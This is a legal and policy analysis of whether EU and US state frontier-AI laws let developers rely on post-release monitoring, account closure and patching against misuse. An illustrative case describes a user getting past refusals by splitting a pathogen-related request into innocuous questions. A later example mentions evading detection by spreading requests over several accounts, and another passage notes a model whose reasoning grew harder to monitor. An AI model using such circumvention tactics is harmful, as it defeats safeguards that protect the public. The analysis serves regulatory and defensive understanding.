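# Post-market monitoring duties and whether regulators accept reactive safeguards against AI misuse

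## What are reactive safeguards, and why does their timing matter in law?

Developers of advanced AI models try to stop people from using their models to write malicious code, run frauds, plan an attack with a biological weapon or cause other harm. Preventive safeguards act before misuse has produced anything harmful. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, block harmful answers while the model is producing them, or give only vetted customers access to a risky capability. Reactive safeguards act after misuse has begun or after someone has found a weakness. The developer can detect abuse in its records, close accounts, patch the model or its filters and, as a last resort, withdraw the model.

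The European Union's 2024 AI Act and newer laws in California, New York and Illinois govern how developers of the most capable models handle such risks. Each imposes some duties at a model's release and others afterwards. Reactive safeguards are hard to fit into this scheme because a developer has to decide whether to release a model before there is any misuse to react to.

### One misuse, followed through time

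In a hypothetical case, a company releases a chat model on 1 March. It has filtered the training data to remove laboratory methods that could make a pathogen more dangerous, trained the model to refuse questions about them, and put a classifier (a smaller program that scores text for danger) between the model and its users. On 9 March a user gets past these safeguards by splitting a forbidden request into a dozen questions that each look like coursework, and the model answers them. On 11 March a monitoring program that scores accounts on their whole stored conversation history flags the user. An employee reads the log the next day and closes the account. Engineers then reproduce the method, retrain the classifier to recognise it, and deploy the new version on 20 March.

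The safeguards in place on 1 March are all preventive. The flag, the closure and the patch are reactive. The account is closed three days after the first harmful answer, and the user can keep asking until then. The patch comes eleven days after that answer. Until it does, the trick works for anyone who knows it, including the first user if opening a new account requires only a new e-mail address. Nothing the company does on 12 or 20 March retrieves the text the user already has.

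Whether a safeguard is preventive or reactive depends on when it acts, not on the technology it uses. A classifier is preventive if it reads an answer as the model writes it and can stop it, but reactive if it runs overnight on the day's logs. A patch can be both, since it responds to a user who misused the model on 9 March and guards against anyone who tries the same thing on 21 March.

How much the delay matters depends on the harm and on how the company distributes the model. If a dozen answers are enough to help someone culture a pathogen, closing the account after three days is too late. But closing it then would stop most of a fraud that needs the model to write to thousands of victims over several months. If the company had published the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make the model work) for anyone to download, it would have no logs to reread and no account to close,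 and releasing a patched version would not change the copies people already had.

Legal texts do not always sort the tools this way. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, includes a recital on systems that can generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The recital's list of measures "to prevent" such output includes data cleaning and refusal training, but also abuse detection and "notice and action mechanisms", under which a provider responds to reports. An engineer would call at least the last of these reactive. A company that describes its monitoring to a regulator as prevention is therefore not necessarily misusing the word, so it is safer to classify a measure by when it takes effect than by the company's label.

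### Proof before sale and duties after it

Legislators have two basic ways to control a risky product. They can bar its sale until the maker or an outside body has shown that it meets stated requirements. Or they can let the maker sell it first, then require the maker to monitor how it performs, report accidents, and repair or recall whatever turns out to be dangerous. Many regimes combine the two. For example, a new medicine needs approval before pharmacies may stock it, and its manufacturer must keep collecting reports of side effects for as long as patients take it.

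The AI Act comes out of this tradition. Nathalie Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes it as "product safety legislation at heart", since it treats AI systems like products that harmonised European rules have to make safe, with stricter rules for higher risks. Its vocabulary shows the descent. The list of definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3* contains the following terms, all of them familiar to a manufacturer of toys or machinery:

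- *Placing on the market* is the first making available of an AI system or general-purpose AI model in the EU. Supply in the course of a commercial activity counts even if it is free of charge, so a free chat service can qualify.
- *Conformity assessment* is the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements for such systems.
- A *post-market monitoring system* covers all the activities by which a provider collects and reviews experience from the use of its systems, in order to find any need to "immediately apply any necessary corrective or preventive actions".
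- *Withdrawal* means keeping a system that is already in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. *Recall* goes further: the provider gets the system back from those who use it, or disables it.

That list has no separate entry for corrective action. In practice, the term covers anything a provider does to end a risk it has found after release, from a small fix to a recall.

Conformity assessment is the clearest example of requiring proof before sale. For some high-risk systems, the amended Act assigns it to the AI Office, the Commission body that also supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office must have outside bodies carry out the tests, which verify that the system may be sold. Conformity assessment applies only to high-risk systems, meaning those with sensitive uses, such as biometric identification or the administration of justice, and those that serve as safety components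 of regulated products. General-purpose models, the kind behind chat assistants and coding agents, do not undergo it and are subject to separate duties.

The ideas borrowed from product law also fit AI models imperfectly. Article 3 defines post-market monitoring, withdrawal and recall for AI *systems*, the finished applications, while most of the argument about misuse concerns the models inside them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also change it overnight for every user, or switch it off, whereas a car maker that finds a fault has to trace its customers and persuade them to visit a garage. This difference is probably the best argument for giving reactive safeguards more weight in AI than product law usually gives to repairs.

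The argument against it is that product rules deal mostly with defects and careless users, while misuse of a model often involves someone who is searching for a weak spot and will look for another once the company has closed the first. The Act's concept for this is *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which Article 3 defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". Any developer can foresee that some users will try to get past the refusals. It is harder to say whether the developer could have foreseen the dozen innocent-looking questions of 9 March, and the definition leaves open how specific the foresight has to be. A narrower reading leaves more misuse to be handled by detection and patching.

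### The laws in outline

The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began to apply in 2025, but the Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines only a year later, in August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*). The strictest duties fall on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could cause large-scale harm.

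Those providers can demonstrate compliance through the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, particularly its Safety and Security chapter. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the Code, and signing it is voluntary. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Providers that don't sign the Code have the same legal duties and must show compliance by other means.

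California was the first of the three states to legislate. Its law, listed in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law's heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenues above $500 million. The law concerns catastrophic risk, which is broadly the risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Most everyday misuse, including typical online fraud, falls far below these thresholds.

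New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took longer to settle. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate as *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

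| Regime | Whom it covers | When it applies | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: general-purpose models | Providers that place such models on the EU market, with extra duties for models with systemic risk | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| AI Act: high-risk systems | Mainly providers and deployers of AI systems in listed sensitive uses or regulated products | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system | National authorities; the AI Office for most systems that a provider builds on its own model |
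| The Code: Safety and Security chapter | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk | Published 10 July 2025; voluntary | The AI Office, as supervisor of the underlying duties in the AI Act |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, with most duties only for large ones | Since 1 January 2026 | Attorney General. Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | From 1 January 2027 | Attorney General, alongside a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
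| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same thresholds | From 1 January 2027; safety framework and yearly audit from 1 January 2028 | Attorney General. Incident reports also go to the state emergency management agency |

Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) is this report's source on the EU's transition period for older models. The July 2026 amendment set the dates for high-risk systems after delays in preparing the technical standards and national bodies that the rules depend on.

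American lawyers disagree about whether the three state laws form a common standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and, in effect, a national standard, because developers will operate their models in those states as well as everywhere else. Levi and colleagues see an "emerging patchwork" of state rules. The statutes' central definitions of who is covered match almost word for word, which supports the first view, but the laws differ on deadlines and audits. Penalties are modest everywhere in the United States. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one in New York and Illinois. By contrast, a developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million in the EU.

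### Three questions that are easy to confuse

When a company defends a release by pointing to its monitoring, it raises at least three legal questions. Must a developer monitor its model after release? May it count that monitoring as mitigation, and so lower its estimate of the remaining risk because it expects to catch abusers? And may it rely on monitoring to justify a release that its preventive safeguards alone would not have justified?

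Suppose the invented company's testers had found in February, before release, that one determined attempt in fifty got past the refusals and the classifier. A duty to monitor requires the company to build the program that rereads conversations, but doesn't determine whether it may release the model on 1 March. Permission to count monitoring lets the company write in its risk assessment that it expects to close most abusive accounts before their owners have assembled anything useful. Only the answer to the last question determines whether the company may then release on schedule or must first spend the spring repairing the classifier.

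A law can require monitoring only so that the authorities hear of accidents, without counting it in the decision on release. Or it can count monitoring only if the provider also meets a minimum standard of prevention. The amended AI Act roughly follows the second approach for the sexual imagery described above. Since 2 December 2026, a provider may not place on the market a system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates such material unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards "to reliably prevent" that outcome and also "to correct observed or reported misuse". Both conditions must be met, so quick correction cannot make up for missing prevention. The rule covers only that imagery, so it doesn't show how the law treats biological weapons or cyberattacks, for which the Code and the state laws use different wording.

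Companies and their critics both tend to confuse these questions. Companies sometimes answer the third by saying that they monitor as the law requires, which answers only the first. The opposite mistake is to assume that a law requiring developers to patch weaknesses after release must also allow release with weaknesses they already know about. That doesn't follow, just as a duty to recall cars with bad brakes doesn't imply permission to sell them.

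## What does the EU AI Act require before and after release?

The AI Act has one set of rules for high-risk AI systems and another for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and reactive safeguards carry different weight under each. The provider of a high-risk system must reduce risk through design as far as it can and establish before sale that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and mitigate that risk, but the Act doesn't prescribe how. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own model with systemic risk must follow both sets of rules.

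### High-risk systems: design comes first

Suppose the company whose chat model a user misused on 9 March also sells a system that ranks job applicants. Annex III to the Act lists recruitment as a sensitive use, so the system is high-risk. Recruiters type their criteria in ordinary language, and one will eventually tell the system to mark down women who seem likely to take maternity leave.

Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, the company must run a risk management system for as long as the product exists. It has to analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended. It then estimates the risks under reasonably foreseeable misuse, and later adds any that post-market monitoring brings to light. The company could hardly call the recruiter's request unforeseeable. The European Commission's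 *Recital 65* ties foreseeable misuse to "readily predictable human behaviour" in the context of the particular system. (A recital explains the purpose of a law and guides its interpretation, but creates no duties of its own.)

Article 9 is unclear on whether the provider must also act on that misuse. The step on adopting risk management measures refers only to the risks of intended use. But a later paragraph requires the provider to eliminate or reduce the risks "identified and evaluated" in all the steps, and recital 65 calls for mitigation of foreseeable misuse as well. Together, these passages make it difficult to argue that a provider may study misuse without acting on it.

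Under Article 9, the provider must also first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible". Where appropriate, it must then add mitigation and control measures for the risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give information and, if necessary, training to deployers, the organisations that use the system. The remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, must be acceptable. For the recruitment system, the provider might design the model's input to leave out career gaps and family details, add a control that blocks criteria that look discriminatory, and warn employers against such criteria in the instructions.

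Reviewing the logs every week and suspending employers who abuse the system would be a reactive safeguard, which fits only among the mitigation and control measures. The company may count it towards an acceptable residual risk, but only for risks that design could not remove. Which risks those are depends on the meaning of "technically feasible". No known method makes a language model immune to rephrased requests, so a provider could argue that much of the misuse is not technically feasible to prevent through design. An authority could answer that the company might have limited recruiters to a fixed menu of criteria.

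Two limits favour the provider. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information. Read literally, this excludes any risk that only policing users could reduce. Under Recital 65, measures against foreseeable misuse should not require "specific additional training" of the system, though the recital encourages such training where necessary. A company that would rather filter the recruiters' requests than retrain its model can cite that recital.

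Before placing the system on the market, the provider must test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. For discriminatory requests, the provider would have to decide what share may get through, then measure whether the system stays below that share. It cannot replace this test with a forecast of how quickly its staff would catch the requests that get through.

### Assessment before sale, correction after it

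Conformity assessment under Article 43 makes this work a formal condition of sale, but an outside body does not always check it. Of the sensitive uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies, according to a recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026), which amends the Act. Providers of the other systems on that list assess their own compliance. For AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, the manufacturer follows the procedure in the product's own legislation, with the AI Act's requirements added. If that legislation lets manufacturers avoid an outside body by applying harmonised standards, they may do so only if they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for the AI.

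The maker of the recruitment system would therefore have to write the technical documentation that an authority uses to assess its compliance. This documentation must include the plan for post-market monitoring, so a provider has to prepare its monitoring before the first sale.

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to the technology and the risk. Waiting for complaints would not be enough. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still complies with the requirements it had to meet at the outset, including those on risk management. Where relevant, the analysis must also cover interaction with other AI systems. Monitoring is therefore a continuing check on the provider's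 earlier proof of compliance, and nothing in Article 72 lets a provider sell a system first and complete that proof with data from customers.

If a provider considers, or has reason to consider, that its system does not conform to the Act, Article 20 requires it to "immediately take the necessary corrective actions" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 20 AI Act Corrective actions and duty of information*). The provider can bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, and must inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights of the kind that triggers action by market authorities, the provider must also investigate the causes immediately. Article 73 covers the reporting of serious incidents.

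The company must correct the system for non-conformity, which is narrower than misuse. If recruiters discover a phrasing that defeats the filter every time, the company has reason to think the system no longer meets its thresholds, and must act. But a single abusive request that gets through may not show non-conformity if such requests get through no more often than the company measured and accepted before sale.

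### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Most of these duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)), six days before the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III would have started to apply. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, including Articles 9 and 20. Those sections classify high-risk systems and set out the requirements for them and the duties of their providers.

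Article 43 is in Section 5 of Chapter III and Article 72 is in Chapter IX, so both kept the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026. In practice they have almost nothing to apply to, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are not yet applicable, nor are the requirements against which a provider would assess or monitor it. The sensible reading is that a provider needs its monitoring system when those requirements start to apply, although this is not explicit in any provision.

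| Provision | Subject | Applies on paper from | Practical effect from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 9 and 20 | Risk management; corrective action | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Same dates |
| Articles 43 and 72 | Conformity assessment; post-market monitoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, as above |
| Article 55 | Models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Same date, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
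| Articles 91 to 93 and 101 | Commission powers and fines for models | 2 August 2026 | Same date |

The Omnibus amended only the third paragraph of Article 72 and left the duty to monitor unchanged. The earlier version, preserved in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX*, required the Commission to set out a template for the monitoring plan in a binding act by 2 February 2026. The Commission must now issue guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. The European Parliament and Council call the template voluntary in their recitals and say the change lets providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. The guidance deadline falls three months before the rules start to apply to providers in Annex III fields.

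Under a transitional rule, high-risk systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are exempt until their providers significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A small repair to a filter would probably not count as a significant change, but rebuilding the safety architecture might, and that would bring the whole system under the Act. Providers of older systems therefore have some reason to keep their repairs small.

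### Article 55, point by point

The duties for the most capable models are already in force. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* says this threshold is under review. The Act's definition of systemic risk, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, covers risks specific to high-impact capabilities that significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. The harm must also be able to spread "at scale". This excludes one user's small fraud but could include a model that helps many people break into hospital networks.

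Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* carries the text of the main paragraph, which has four points:

- **(a) Evaluation.** The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model much as a hostile user would. The provider must document the tests, whose purpose is to identify and mitigate systemic risks.
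- **(b) Assessment and mitigation.** The provider must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use.
- **(c) Serious incidents.** The provider must track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities, together with possible corrective measures.
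- **(d) Cybersecurity.** The provider must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

In the earlier example, testers found in February that one determined attempt in fifty got past the safeguards. Point (a) required the company to look for such a result and record it, and point (b) requires it to mitigate the risk. Neither point sets a pass mark, gives an order of remedies as Article 9 does, or requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. "Mitigate" is broad enough to cover both improving a classifier, which makes a harmful answer less likely, and closing accounts, which limits how much a user obtains. Since point (b) covers risks from the model's use, some of the mitigation must happen after release.

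Article 55's silence looks deliberate because legislators included a ranking and a minimum standard elsewhere in the Act. Article 9 puts design ahead of control. The recital on the 2026 ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual imagery treats preventive measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. Legislators also amended dozens of provisions in 2026 but did not change Article 55.

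But the missing ranking in Article 55 may only mean that legislators left the question to the codes of practice and technical standards that are supposed to supply the detail. Also, a measure that starts after the harm is complete does not "mitigate" that harm, even if it protects later victims. Closing an account after three days could therefore not satisfy point (b) for the pathogen answers, though it might for a slow fraud. The facts of a particular risk can thus require prevention, even though the article sets no general preference for it.

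Point (c) requires the provider to report possible corrective measures, but not to carry them out. Article 20, by contrast, requires the provider of a high-risk system to correct it immediately. A model provider's duty to patch therefore has to come either from an order of the Commission or from point (b), since a weakness that someone has exploited is a risk to mitigate.

Recital 114 calls for model evaluations, in particular before the model is first placed on the market. It also says providers should continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks, for example through post-market monitoring and appropriate measures along the model's entire lifecycle. Recital 115 covers serious incidents that happen despite the provider's efforts to identify and prevent risks, which implies that the provider tried prevention first. Its passage on cybersecurity also mentions the circumvention of safety measures.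 Releasing a model with no preventive safeguards and planning to deal with incidents as they came would be hard to reconcile with recital 115. The recitals don't specify how good the prevention must be, or whether strong monitoring can make up for a weak filter.

### Why Article 72 stops at systems

Article 72 requires post-market monitoring only from providers of high-risk AI *systems*. The data they collect must show continuing compliance with requirements that do not apply to models. A company that offers only a model therefore has no duties under Article 72, even though Recital 114 mentions post-market monitoring.

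After release, Article 55(1) binds the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, mainly through the duties to mitigate risks from the model's use and to keep track of serious incidents. The provider cannot do either without some knowledge of what happens to the model after release, so Article 55(1) implies a duty to monitor. This duty is much less definite than the one in Article 72. Article 55 requires no monitoring plan and doesn't specify what data to collect or how actively to look for it. Companies that follow the Code of Practice accept more detailed commitments.

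Article 72 can still affect a model provider in two ways. If the company builds a high-risk system on its own model, as with the recruitment system, it is also a system provider, and Article 72 will apply to that product. If another firm builds the system, Article 25 requires a written agreement between that firm and its suppliers, including the model provider, on the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply. The firm would presumably want to hear about newly discovered weaknesses. The Omnibus exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools and components from this requirement, but not suppliers of general-purpose models.

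### The legal weight of the Code

Article 55 states its duties broadly, and its second paragraph gives providers three ways to show compliance. A provider can rely on a code of practice until a harmonised European standard is available. It can comply with such a standard, in which case the authorities presume that it meets the duties the standard covers (a presumption of conformity). Or it can demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

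A code of practice has less legal force than a standard. A recital of the Omnibus states that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity. For that reason, the legislators removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal implementing act. The Commission instead publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, and providers may rely on a code that it finds adequate. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed in August 2025 that the present Code is adequate.

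Signing the Code gives a company a recognised method and a clearer idea of what the AI Office will look for, but it does not give the company immunity. The Code adds a requirement that signatories decide before release whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable. If a company applies that test faithfully and concludes that detection and patching suffice, the Commission could still find that it had not mitigated the risk as Article 55 requires, and the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision. In practice, the Commission would have to justify punishing a company for following a method it had declared adequate. A company that has not signed can argue for relying more on reactive safeguards, but it has to persuade the Commission without an accepted method to support its case.

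### The Commission's powers over models

Models undergo no conformity assessment, so a provider does not need the Commission's permission to release one. The Commission instead controls models through its powers to investigate and intervene, which it has held since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists evaluating models before release among these powers, but the Act does not require providers to wait for an evaluation.

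The European Commission can begin by using *Article 91* to request the documentation a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any further information necessary to assess compliance. In the example, it could ask for the February test results and whatever analysis the company relied on to conclude that it would catch the attempts that got through.

*Article 92* of the AI Act allows the AI Office to test a model when the information gathered is not enough to assess compliance. The office may also test a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, allows the Commission to demand access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure,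 and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This helps evaluators judge reactive safeguards, because a provider that knew which accounts were theirs could watch them more closely than ordinary users.

Article 93 gives the European Commission the power to intervene. The Commission may request that a provider take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain general duties for model providers. It may also request mitigation measures where an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, or ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although these are called requests, the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. Before making a request, the AI Office may open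 a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission may make binding any mitigation commitments the provider offers.

The first of these powers does not mention Article 55. The Commission must carry out an evaluation before it can demand better mitigation of a systemic risk, such as a better classifier. Taken literally, the text lets it demand restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model without an evaluation, as long as the measure is necessary and appropriate. The principle of proportionality, which obliges EU authorities to prefer the least restrictive measure that works, would probably stop the Commission from using this harsher power merely to avoid an evaluation.

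In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests, the Implementing Regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures on a prima facie finding of infringement, before it opens formal proceedings. These measures can include keeping a model off the market, which is the closest the Commission comes to blocking a release in advance. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act do not expressly grant this power, and the Implementing Regulation is based on provisions that allow the Commission to lay down procedures. A company that received such an order could well argue in court that a procedural regulation cannot create such a power.

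The European Commission's *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently infringed the relevant provisions of the Act, including Article 55. The Commission may also fine a provider for withholding documents or access, supplying misleading information or ignoring a request under Article 93. The need for intention or negligence gives some protection to a company surprised by a method of attack that nobody had foreseen, but much less to one that knew in February that one attempt in fifty succeeded.

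Fixing a problem quickly can lower the fine, because the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, along with commitments made under a code of practice. But the fix does not undo the infringement. If a company released a model on 1 March and patched it on 20 March, the Commission could still examine whether the company had mitigated the risk adequately at release. It generally has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continued, from its end.

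## Does the EU Code of Practice allow release on the strength of detection and patching?

The Code can allow it, but only if the developer shows before release that detection and patching reduce the risk to an acceptable level, with a safety margin in case they fail. Its Safety and Security chapter doesn't rank preventive safeguards above reactive ones or require a minimum level of prevention. But if misuse can cause harm within hours, a developer that relies on detection alone will struggle to show that the risk is acceptable.

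### From risk tiers to a decision

A signatory begins by writing a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will keep the systemic risks of its models acceptable. The chapter's text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lets the signatory decide what "acceptable" means but prescribes the procedure. Under Measure 4.1, the signatory sets measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on what the model can do. At least one tier must lie above the level the model has reached. The signatory may add other metrics, such as estimates of the risk itself. It must use tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people. For any other risk, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

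A developer might define cyber tier 1 as a model that can explain known software flaws and write simple code to exploit them, tier 2 as one that can break into a poorly defended company network without human help, and tier 3 as one that can do the same to a well-defended network. Reaching tier 2 doesn't in itself make the model too dangerous to release. The Framework must also outline which safeguards the developer would need at each tier, and there the developer first commits to a position on reactive safeguards. It might write that tier 2 requires real-time filtering, or that a weekly review of the logs is enough. Either way, it must justify how its use of the tiers ensures that the risk is acceptable.

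Detection and patching don't change what a model can do, so a tier based on capability does not reflect them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly criticises capability thresholds for serving as a proxy for risk without expressing the likelihood or severity of harm. A developer that wants its detection of misuse to count therefore also needs to estimate the risk that remains with its safeguards in place. The Code requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm, although a qualitative score such as "moderate" is enough.

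The signatory then applies its criteria with a safety margin, which must allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, and safeguards that people circumvent, deactivate or subvert. The Code gives no formula for the margin, but an example shows how it can change a decision. Suppose a developer's limit is five seriously damaging attacks a year. It expects 40 capable attackers to try, and its monitoring stopped 90 percent of simulated attackers in time. That leaves four attacks, which is within the limit. If attackers learn to spread their requests over several accounts and the monitoring stops only 80 percent, the number rises to eight. A margin that covered this drop would rule out release until the developer had improved its monitoring or added a safeguard that doesn't depend on it.

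Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or foreseeably soon won't be, it must make them acceptable "prior to proceeding". It must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards, and reassess the risks. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) likewise interprets the measure as a duty to restrict deployment or refrain from it when the risks are unacceptable.

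This order limits what patching can justify. A patch already in place counts towards the decision, and so can a proven ability to patch quickly, because it gives the developer a reason to expect that new weaknesses will be short-lived. But if a known weakness makes the risk unacceptable, the developer has to repair it before release. In the earlier example, the company knew in February that one determined attempt in fifty got past its safeguards. Under the Code, it could still release on 1 March if it could justify the risk at that failure rate, but if it needed the patch to make the risk acceptable, it had to patch first.

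### The justification that goes to the AI Office

Under Measure 7.2, the signatory's Model Report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Under Measure 7.3, the report must also describe each safeguard and its limitations. It must compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when the model is "fully elicited", meaning that testers have used prompts, tools and further training to bring out all its abilities. This comparison lets the AI Office see how much of the case for release depends on the safeguards.

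A signatory that relies on detection will have to include in its report conditions under which detection fails. These could include staff taking longer than a stated number of hours to close an abusive account, or the spread of a jailbreak (wording that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse) that the monitoring program doesn't recognise. When such a condition occurs, the signatory must update the report.

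OpenAI's recent release of GPT-6 Astra shows why these conditions matter. According to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026), OpenAI reported that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's underlying alignment, and stated that it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. Such a commitment would fit well among the conditions in a Model Report, provided the developer also specified how it measures the loss.

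Signatories must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. They may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the office believes they are acting in good faith, but they must then provide an interim report, including the justification, without delay. Release doesn't depend on the office's approval, so the developer judges whether its proof is good enough. Unless the office intervenes early, it can dispute that judgement only after release.

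### What counts as a safeguard

Measure 5.1's examples of safety mitigations include both preventive safeguards, such as data filtering and refusal training, and reactive ones. "Monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and/or outputs" covers both a classifier that blocks an answer in real time and a program that scans past conversations. A signatory may also limit access to vetted users and expand it gradually "based on post-market monitoring". Account closures and patches aren't listed, but they surely qualify, because the list only gives examples and Measure 1.2 requires signatories to keep implementing mitigations throughout the model's life in response to monitoring and incidents.

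Two of the chapter's recitals also help a developer that relies on reactive safeguards. One calls for recognizing alternative methods that demonstrably achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. The other extends the assessment to the system architecture and software around the model, so a company that runs its model on its own servers can include its account controls and monitoring programs in the case for release and doesn't have to prove that the model is safe on its own.

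But monitoring counts as a safety mitigation under Commitment 5 only if it leads to something that limits harm, such as closing an account. The Code places post-market monitoring under Commitment 3, on risk analysis, because its purpose is to find out whether a risk is still acceptable. Collecting this information does not by itself reduce the risk. The glossary classes incident reporting as a "governance mitigation", but Measure 4.2 calls for safety or security mitigations when a risk is unacceptable, so a developer cannot justify a release by improving its incident reporting.

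Measure 5.1 also requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", in light of how the developer distributes the model. The word "including" introduces this requirement, and the glossary defines that word as marking the minimum that a term requires. A set of safeguards that fails under attack is therefore not "appropriate", however well it handles ordinary users. To be robust, a refusal has to hold up when a user rephrases the request, and detection has to cope with people who open new accounts, divide the work between them, pose as authorised security testers, or finish before anyone looks. If the developer publishes the model's weights, detection can contribute very little.

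The word "sufficiently" does not specify how strong the safeguards must be. It is also unclear whether each safeguard must be robust or only the combination. The second interpretation makes more sense, because developers combine safeguards to cover each other's gaps. Under that interpretation, a weak log review could be part of a strong set of safeguards but could not replace that set.

### What the tests must show

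Under Appendix 3.3, signatories must test safeguards more broadly and deeply, including under attack, the more their acceptance decision depends on them. They must use state-of-the-art techniques and consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. A developer can test log review lightly if it is only a backup, but if the release depends on it, the developer needs to test the whole process, from the program that flags a conversation to the employee who closes the account.

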